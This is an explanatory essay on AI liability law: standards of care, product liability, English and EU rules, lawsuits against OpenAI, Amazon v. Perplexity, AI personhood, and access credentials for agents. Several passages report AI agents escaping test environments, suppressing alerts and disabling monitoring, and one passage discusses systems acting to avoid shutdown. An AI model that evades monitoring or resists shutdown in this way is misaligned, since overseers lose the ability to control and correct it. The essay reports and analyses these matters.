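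Juries rarely do this calculation, and in a real case nobody would know that the risk was exactly 2%. The test results and audit files behind a certificate can help them estimate the risk. If the vendor's own tests showed that the agent chose the wrong item in one order out of 500, the patient's lawyers could use that number to argue that the risk was large and that the vendor knew about it.

### Common practice is only evidence

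Hand also wrote the leading American opinion on industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radio receivers missed storm warnings, and the barges they were towing sank in the storm. Only some tugs carried radios then. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) explains that Hand found the owners negligent anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

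The vendor therefore can't defend itself just by proving that no other vendor has a person confirm unfamiliar orders. Common practice still matters as evidence. If most competitors had such a check, the patient could easily show that it was affordable.

Medicine is the main exception, because courts there largely let the profession's own practice define reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI developers will receive the same deference. AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not need a licence that can be taken away. This seems a good reason for courts to keep the final decision on what counts as reasonable care.

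### When breaking a rule is enough

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a written rule can settle breach if the rule is part of the law. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a New York court applied the doctrine to someone who drove a buggy at night without the lights that state law required. It applies only if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred.

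The violation must also be logically linked to the carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a practitioner who had no medical licence. The appeals court held that the missing licence did not by itself show that the treatment was careless. Similarly, a vendor that never applied for an AI certificate may still have checked its agent's orders well.

*Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), one of the cases Hurwitz and Lu discuss, illustrates that courts treat private standards differently from legal requirements. The court accepted the National Electrical Safety Code and the power company's internal standards only as evidence of whether the company had taken due care. But the company had also failed to comply with a government permit, and that failure supported a finding of negligence per se.

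Violating a legal requirement does more to prove negligence than complying with one does to disprove it. A requirement normally sets a minimum, so a company can obey every rule and still be negligent. Legislatures have created most of the exceptions, such as the statutory defences in some American states.

### What 107 court decisions show

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts use standards by searching the legal database Westlaw for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 decisions with a relevant discussion of standards. Most of the decisions they describe concern older technologies, including ladders, forklifts and power lines.

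A party almost never wins a case just because it followed a standard, and rarely loses just because it didn't. The weight courts give a standard depends largely on what the party is trying to prove.

| What the party wanted to show | Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant was careless or the product defective | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* | Jurors could consider ISO standards, but a violation would not be an automatic breach |
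| A safer design was possible | *Sappington v. Skyjack* | An expert could rely on a standard published after the product was made |
| The industry knew of a danger | *Fillingane v. Siemens* | A standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 |
| The user was to blame | *Whyte v. Stanley Works* | Jurors could not hear about a hammer standard, because they might think it bound the user |
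| The seller's claims were misleading | *Herrera v. Sherrill* | Experts could say that the seller advertised compliance without testing for it |
| The defendant deserved no punishment | *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* | No punitive damages, because the forklift met the relevant standards |

Whether a standard predates an injury will matter a great deal for AI. If AIUC-1 adds a check on unfamiliar orders in its July edition, a patient injured in May could use the new edition to show that the check was possible, but it would be much weaker evidence that the vendor should have known about the check then.

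A standard must also fit the defendant. Several courts refused to hold manufacturers to workplace safety rules because those rules apply to employers. Similarly, the AI company, the vendor and the hospital group could each argue that a standard was written for one of the others.

Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the dispute was about evidence, especially whether an expert could testify. Judges tend to admit experts who explain why a standard applies and then apply it to the facts, and they sometimes exclude those who merely list standards. The patient's expert could therefore use AIUC-1 to explain how a careful vendor tests an agent, even if this vendor never adopted the standard.

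### How far to trust the survey

After one of them and a research assistant had summarised the cases, Hurwitz and Lu asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro to look for further patterns in the material and to write a first draft of the survey and of the lessons for AI. They then revised the draft. They disclose all this and quote some of their prompts. One of their checks was to ask ChatGPT whether it was making anything up, which is a weak test, because a model that produces a false case may also produce a false assurance that the case is real.

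The article still contains at least one error. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which merges two separate decisions that the article cites correctly elsewhere. That is a reason to check individual cases before relying on them. The main finding is much safer to rely on, because it agrees with what courts have said since *The T.J. Hooper*.

Hurwitz and Lu say their sample is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis. They don't count how often a standard decided the outcome, so "rarely" is their judgment after reading the cases. They also included only reported decisions, many of which are rulings on whether to admit evidence, and this probably makes the role of evidence look larger than it is.

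A survey of reported decisions also leaves out cases that settle. A vendor that ignored a well-known standard may pay the patient early to keep a jury from hearing about it. Standards could therefore influence settlements considerably more than judgments, and the survey would not show it.

### A partial shield and a partial sword

The legal scholar Gary Marchant wants courts to give standards more weight, at least for self-driving cars. Under his proposal, as Ronen Avraham summarises it in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a court would presume that a manufacturer had taken due care if it followed recognised safety standards (a partial shield) and that it had been careless if it ignored them (a partial sword). Either side could rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the standard was outdated or that the manufacturer had used a better method.

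Marchant would go further on punitive damages and have compliance with a standard almost always rule them out. Courts in the surveyed cases already tend to decide that way. It is hard to call a company reckless if it followed a serious safety standard, unless it knew of a danger the standard missed.

Following a safety standard costs money, so the proposal partly aims to give companies more reason to do it by offering them some protection in court. Marchant also argues that private standards draw on technical expertise that regulators and jurors lack.

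Hurwitz and Lu are more doubtful about new standards. Industry practice deserves respect in court largely because it reflects years of accidents and corrections, and AI standards have had little time to build up that experience. Both arguments are reasonable, and which applies depends on the standard. A standard with tests that are revised after real failures would earn a presumption sooner than one that mainly asks for documented procedures.

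The shield would also work badly if companies could choose among several standards. A vendor could claim the shield with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the patient could point to the more specific safeguards in AIUC-1. According to Avraham, Marchant would have courts consider how widely an industry uses a standard, how credible its publisher is and how well it fits the technology. This would help, but a judge would have to weigh these factors in each case.

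Manufacturers could also write weak standards and then cite compliance as a defence. Avraham suggests that standard-setters might have to face some liability if they get a standard badly wrong. Current law imposes little such liability. Verbruggen found that American courts usually decide that a standards organisation owes no duty of care to people harmed by its product standards, and that there is almost no European case law on the question. The injured patient would probably have no claim against whoever wrote the vendor's standard.

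### Does NIST's framework already define reasonable care?

The rulings so far do not establish NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the definition of reasonable care for AI. Hurwitz and Lu write that courts have adopted few AI frameworks, and they cite no decision that measures a defendant's care by NIST's. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to the NIST framework.

The early AI cases concerned questions other than the weight of a standard. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. She alleged that the company had failed to build in protections. In May 2025 the judge let the main claims proceed and refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. News of a settlement came in January 2026, before a trial could establish what protections a careful company would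 have had.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, the judge let Tesla cite SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, as evidence that the driver had to supervise the car at all times. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than 240 million dollars, most of it in punitive damages. But J3016 doesn't set a safety test, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a company that had passed one would fare.

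At least one tribunal has ruled on reasonable care for a chatbot without relying on any AI standard. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It was a small claim in Canada, so an American framework was unlikely to come up.

NIST's framework will probably appear in court first through expert witnesses, as Hurwitz and Lu predict. It recommends that organisations identify and manage risks, but it doesn't cover the patient's main question, which is whether a person should confirm an order for an unfamiliar catheter.

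### Product liability: should the jury hear about the standard?

The patient may also be able to sue for a defective product if the court accepts that software is a product. Product liability is often strict, so the patient must prove a defect and the harm it caused but need not prove carelessness. Under American law, a product is defective if it departs from its intended design, if the design itself is unsafe, or if the warnings are inadequate.

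Courts disagree about whether a manufacturer may defend its design by showing that it followed a standard. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. Compliance with such a rule counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not rule out a defect.

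Hurwitz and Lu cite this passage to support considering industry standards too. But the passage covers only statutes and regulations, so an agent that fails to meet a private standard such as AIUC-1 would not automatically be defective. Many courts do let juries consider private standards as one factor among several.

In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may not use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that its design was safe. The Pennsylvania test weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. In the court's view, evidence of compliance "diverts attention from the product's attributes" to the manufacturer's conduct and the opinion of a standards organisation.

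This makes some sense, since a catheter order is equally dangerous whether or not the vendor has a certificate. But a good standard contains information about the product, such as which failures engineers expect and which safeguards work. California allows a narrower use. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court accepted that industry custom can help a jury judge whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost, though the manufacturer can't use custom to argue that it was careful.

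The vendor's certificate could therefore be useful in one state and inadmissible in another. If the patient sued in Pennsylvania for both negligence and defective design, the same jury could consider the certificate on the negligence claim but would have to ignore it on the design claim.

### Europe's new presumption of defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability and expressly covers software and AI systems as products, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

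An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
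- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

The audit file matters in the first situation. If an auditor warned the vendor about unfamiliar orders and the vendor withholds the audit report despite a court order to disclose it, the court will presume a defect.

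A voluntary standard has less effect than a mandatory requirement. Failing to meet a harmonised standard does not trigger the second presumption, which applies only when a mandatory requirement is broken. Meeting the standard does not create the opposite presumption either. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the AI Act's presumption of conformity is not a rule about liability for injuries. Because the AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed, AI systems will have fewer mandatory requirements to break until December 2027.

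The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of data not used for work at all. The patient could claim under it, but the hospital group could not use it to recover the price of the catheters. The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but, as Tran notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), never adopted it.

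### English law: contract first, then negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published guidance for English lawyers on 7 July 2026, in a legal statement on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce as an initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges.

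The taskforce concludes that England does not need a special liability regime for AI. According to Clyde & Co, it starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality, so the court must find a responsible person or company. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses. People outside the contract would fall back mainly on negligence. One of Clyde & Co's examples is a patient harmed after a doctor relied on an AI diagnosis.

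Clyde & Co expects English courts to ask whether a company tested its system adequately, used sufficient safeguards, monitored the risks and could have foreseen the harm. A certificate could help answer each question, but the vendor would still have to explain what the tests covered. Being too cautious is also a risk. 5RB's *Liability for AI Harms Legal Statement published* lists potential liability for not using AI among the statement's subjects. A hospital that kept a slow manual ordering system might one day have to justify that choice, much as the tug owners had to justify doing without radios.

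Product liability would probably not help the patient in England. The taskforce thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely to cover software supplied on its own, though it could cover software inside a physical product such as a smart fridge. If the hospital group has sites in England and an EU country, a patient injured at the EU site may need to prove only a defect, while a patient with the same injury in England has to prove carelessness.

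The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to shape how judges think. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, Whittaker notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, which gives that expectation some support.

### How pending lawsuits describe missing safeguards

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The attorney general's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The case has not yet gone to trial.

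*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, rather than for negligence. Much of the argument still resembles one for negligence. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that precautions were available, since OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments.

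In the passages Smalley quotes and describes, the state measures OpenAI mainly against the company's own promises. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while flouting its own policies, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. A company's own policy can be more damaging in court than an outside standard, because the company can hardly argue that it did not know the policy or that the policy was meant for someone else.

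OpenAI replied in a press statement that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It may not use this argument as its legal defence. The argument would be a weak answer to a charge of carelessness under Hand's 1932 reasoning, because other laboratories may also have lacked adequate safeguards. It would be stronger if OpenAI could show that no laboratory knew how to prevent such an escape at a reasonable cost.

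The dates of the evidence could also matter. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Under the reasoning in *Fillingane*, that disclosure can't by itself prove what OpenAI knew in July. It is better evidence that the danger continues, which helps the state's request for a court order. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

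Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, would test the standard of care more directly. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for the "reckless and willful conduct" alleged in the complaint. If the case reaches a jury, OpenAI would have good reason to present any recognised safety standard it followed.

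California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. It alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties would start at about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the state may count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. An order to change its practices would probably matter most, because the judge would have to specify which safeguards OpenAI must use and might find it easiest to name a published standard.

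## Is an AI system a tool, a product, an agent or a person in court?

A court gives an AI system a status when it decides which existing legal category the system fits. A court often has to decide this because of how a statute is worded. For example, hacking laws apply to a person who enters a computer, product liability law to whoever makes or sells a product, and American job discrimination law to employers and their agents. Each decision applies only to the law in question, so the same system can be a tool under one law and a product under another.

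The word "agent" has two meanings in these cases. Engineers use it for software that carries out tasks with little supervision, while lawyers use it for a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. An AI agent is therefore not necessarily an agent in law, and a company can become a legal agent by selling software that engineers would not call an agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

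The most detailed ruling on an AI agent so far concerns the optional assistant in Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity launched in July 2025. The assistant can find products and buy them while logged in to the customer's own account. Comet was at first available only on a 200-dollar monthly plan but became free in October, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026).

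Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the site's public pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website which program is visiting. Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome browser, making the assistant look like a human shopper.

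Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued four days later. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year.

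On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the precedent behind this distinction, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Amazon easily met the loss threshold because its staff had spent many hours building tools to block Comet.

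The order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a billion-dollar bond in case the order turned out to be wrong, but the judge required none. The order never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused it for the length of the appeal on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

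### "A tool, not a person"

The three appeal judges seemed unsure how to think about the assistant when they heard the case in June. According to a report on the investor site Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August, the panel cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The judges first read that word as meaning a person and concluded that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They cited a dictionary and a statutory definition of "whoever" that covers individuals and various kinds of company, but that definition comes from the federal chapter on firearms. The CFAA's own definition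 of "person" ends with any "legal or other entity" but doesn't mention software either, so the result would probably have been the same under that definition.

This phrase has attracted the most attention, but it was not enough to decide the case. A person who uses a tool to enter has still entered, as a burglar with a crowbar has, and Perplexity, as a company, is a person under the act. The judges therefore also had to decide whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through its tool.

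Their answer depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests a page from Amazon. Once the page is on the screen, the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. The panel applied that definition and concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The judges took their description of the system largely from a brief by the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations.

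*Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the court in that case mostly discussed authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

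The ruling on California law is less convincing. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the state's definition of access includes causing input to a computer, and the law also covers a person who causes someone else's access. The panel replied that the customer was still the relevant person. But Perplexity's servers choose the next click, so they arguably cause much of what Comet sends to Amazon.

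The panel also gave little weight to the harm that Amazon described. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that Amazon had argued, among other things, that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. The judges reasoned that customers who chose to use an assistant would blame it for a worse price or product, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

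### What Amazon can still do

The judges ruled only on access, and only on the evidence available at an early stage, writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's loss counted. They also left open whether a developer that controls its agent more closely would itself be accessing the website.

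The hospital group's purchasing agent could easily fall outside the ruling. If it runs on the vendor's servers and logs in to a supplier's ordering system from there, the vendor's computers connect directly to the supplier's. A supplier that had told the vendor to stay out would then have a stronger claim under the CFAA than Amazon had.

A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". An earlier dispute, described by Ropes & Gray, suggests how useful this power could be. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA but later won on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

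The footnote mentions users, and it is Amazon's users who have agreed to its terms. Amazon could enforce those terms by closing accounts, but suing its own customers would be odd. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could break the law by accident if every website sets its own rules on agents. He also sees the opposite problem, that the law did not back Amazon's clearly stated wishes.

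In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026) and that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

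Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon says that Perplexity's servers contacted its own directly, contrary to what Perplexity told the judges. If Amazon can prove this, the main reason for the August ruling would disappear. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted.

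A technical standard could help settle the facts in such disputes by requiring every agent to identify itself and to log which computer sent each request. But a certificate under that standard would not give an agent permission to enter a store whose owner had refused it.

### Other laws, other categories

Three other cases put AI systems, or the companies behind them, into different categories.

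| Case | What the court had to decide | Classification | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who entered Amazon's computers? | The assistant is the customer's tool | Early ruling on an injunction; the case continues |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Who answers for wrong information? | The chatbot is part of the airline's website | Decided in 2024, as a small claim |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Can applicants sue a software vendor for discrimination? | The vendor may be the employers' agent | Claims allowed to proceed; no finding of discrimination |
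| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Can a mother sue over a chatbot app's design? | The app is a product as far as its design is concerned | Claims allowed to proceed; settled before trial |

In *Moffatt*, a customer booked flights after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, the bereavement discount could be claimed afterwards, but according to another page of the same website, it could not. The British Columbia tribunal reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. A standard for chatbot accuracy might have helped the airline show that it had taken care, but it could not have shifted responsibility to the chatbot.

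Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let him pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that if employers hand over their traditional job of rejecting applicants, the company that takes it on can be liable too. In May 2025, the judge let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

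The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, the company, and its software has no legal role of its own. The judge distinguished the software from simple tools such as spreadsheets because it allegedly took part in the decisions. The more the hospital group's nurse-ranking program decides, the more likely a court is to treat the program's vendor as the hospital group's agent. A standard could require the vendor to document whether the program rejects applicants or only sorts them, and to measure how often it selects people from each demographic group. These documents might help or hurt the vendor, but the court would still have to decide how much of the hiring the hospital group had handed over.

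In *Garcia*, the judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed in conversation. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed this distinction, and other judges may draw it differently. A published standard on age checks could serve as evidence in such a case, but it could not make software a product in a state whose courts hold that it is not one.

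Comet could be both a tool and a product. Suppose a design fault made the assistant ignore a customer's instruction to avoid nuts, and the customer had a severe allergic reaction. Under the August ruling, the assistant would still be the customer's tool in hacking law, but a court that followed *Garcia* could treat it as Perplexity's product and let the customer sue over its design. Both classifications can apply because hacking law concerns who entered a computer, while product liability law concerns who supplied something dangerous.

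### Could an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. A company is one, although it has no mind or body, so a legislature could in principle extend the status to an AI system. Some American states have ruled this out in advance. Idaho's legislature declared in 2022 that AI may not be granted personhood, North Dakota's excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah's barred public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. All three laws apply the same rule to animals and parts of the natural environment, which suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for AI.

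The best argument for these laws is that they stop companies from blaming their software, but the tribunal needed no such law to reject Air Canada's attempt to do so. Ruling out one party by statute also doesn't establish who is responsible, so a patient injured by the hospital group's agent would still have to prove a claim against somebody. Standards could help by requiring every system to carry the name of a responsible company, but they couldn't override the statute, however independent a certified system was.

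There may also be a way around the state laws, because a company remains a legal person even if software makes its decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that someone could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars dispute that the statutes allow this.

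In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. The strongest argument for it is that AI agents are hard to count. A single model can run as thousands of copies, and one task can pass through several models, so an injured person may not be able to tell which system did the harm. The corporation would give that person a single named defendant with a bank account.

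The corporation's bank account may be nearly empty, though. Suppose the hospital group put its purchasing agent into a separate corporation with 10,000 dollars, and the agent ordered catheters worth 300,000 dollars. The supplier could normally recover no more than the 10,000 dollars, unless it had obtained a guarantee or a court held the hospital group liable for the corporation's debt. A technical standard could specify which logins, models and records belong to each corporation, but only a legislature could set the minimum capital or insurance, or decide when the owners have to pay.

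A more modest step would be to give an AI system a legal identity without personhood, as American maritime law does for ships. Someone with a claim over a collision can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. The ship has a name and a registration but no rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that societies can assign the rights and duties that make up personhood separately, to solve particular problems. Others could therefore trace and sanction an AI agent through its legal identity without deciding whether it is conscious.

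The comparison with ships fails on payment. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while seizing a copy of a purchasing agent would achieve little if its owner could start another within minutes. An identity would therefore need a deposit or an insurance policy behind it. This proposal depends on technical standards more than the others do, because somebody has to specify how an agent proves its identity and whether it remains the same agent after the vendor replaces its model. But a standard could not determine who must pay the deposit or how large it should be.

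Some scholars would go further as a precaution, for two different reasons. One is that the systems themselves might be harmed. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should start assessing this. It doesn't call for legal personhood, but others could use its reasoning to support some legal protection, because treating a being that can suffer as a tool could be a very serious mistake.

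The other reason is human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. A system that pursues its own goals and expects people to shut it down has little to lose by acting against them first. If it could trade and keep what it earned, it would have a reason to avoid conflict.

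The main objection is that these rights could create the danger they are supposed to prevent. A system that can own property can accumulate it, and one that can copy itself could do so on a very large scale. The rights might also be hard to take back. *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, adds that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liabilities. This criticism applies less to the welfare argument, because a law could protect a system from certain treatment without letting it own anything, much as animal cruelty laws protect animals without making them legal persons.

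A technical standard could describe how to test a system for signs of distress or for attempts to avoid shutdown. But developers could train a system to pass or fail such tests, so the results would be weak evidence about what it experiences or wants. Even with a perfect test, a legislature would have to decide how likely it must be that a system can suffer before the law protects it.

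## How can access conditions produce graduated compliance?

A bank can decide what proof it needs before letting the hospital group's purchasing agent pay an invoice, without deciding whether the agent is a tool, a product or a person. Such a requirement is an access condition, which an AI system or its operator must meet before using something that belongs to somebody else. Marketplaces, payment networks and the keepers of health records can also set access conditions, and AI companies already do so when they admit only vetted users to their most capable models. If a gatekeeper gives more access in return for more proof, operators may comply in steps although no law requires them to, an arrangement called graduated compliance.

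### What happens at the gate

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the bank to pay a supplier $8,000. The bank is the gatekeeper, and its payment system is the asset. The agent presents a credential, a digital file that lists the responsible company, the level of access earned and an expiry date. The issuer has signed the file with a secret key, so the bank can detect a forgery by checking the signature against the issuer's public key.

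The bank's computers repeat this check at each use, not only when the hospital group opens the account. They confirm that the credential is genuine, current and unrevoked, and that its level allows a payment of $8,000. They also log the request and the decision so that the bank can trace problems later. If the agent fails a test, the bank can demote it, for instance by letting it read balances but not make payments. If a thief copies the credential, the issuer can revoke it so that the next request fails.

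A valid credential doesn't prove that the right agent is using it. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying AI agents, points out that credentials can be shared. It also describes a partial remedy, in which a server verifies certain properties of a running program before issuing it a short-lived certificate. A bank could use this method to turn away an agent whose underlying model has changed since its last certification.

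### How far will an operator climb?

The operator is whoever runs the agent and pays for its compliance, here the vendor. If *V* is the yearly value of access at a given level and *C* is the yearly cost of qualifying for that level, the vendor does best at the level where *V* − *C* is largest. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Level | Value of access | Cost of compliance | Net gain |
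|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Certified | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Certified, with insurance and continuous audit | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The vendor stops at the certified level because the top level would bring in another 100 but cost another 120. Moving up becomes worthwhile once the top level's total value exceeds 320. If the bank and the suppliers make it worth 400, the vendor moves up and its total net gain is 220.

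Gatekeepers can also get the vendor to comply more by making certified access less valuable. If certified access were worth only 170, the vendor would net 110 from it and would instead choose the top level, which nets 120. The vendor would then be 20 worse off than before, so a rise in compliance does not show that the ladder has become more attractive.

A gatekeeper could instead abolish the lower levels and admit only insured and audited agents. This vendor would meet those requirements, since it would still gain 120. But top-level access would be worth only 60 to a vendor with a fifth of the business, which would stay out because it would lose 120 by qualifying. If the lower levels remained, the small vendor could register for a net gain of 5. The lower levels therefore keep small operators in the system, but they also let some larger ones stop halfway.

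The vendor may also be able to avoid the gate. Suppose it could give the agent an employee's password so that the agent passes for a person, and that this access is worth 160,000 dollars and costs nothing. The bypass nets the vendor 20,000 dollars more than the certified level, so the vendor will use it unless the expected penalty exceeds that difference. If the bank catches one offender in ten, the penalty, including any lost business, has to exceed 200,000 dollars. The bank might find it easier to block the bypass or make certification cheaper.

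### When the steps hold

The model works only if the gatekeeper can keep the benefits of each level separate. If certified agents could get everything that audited agents get, both levels would be worth 300 and nobody would pay the extra 120. A bank can separate the levels by capping the size of payments at each one. Access to health records is harder to separate, because an agent that has copied a patient's file keeps the copy after a demotion.

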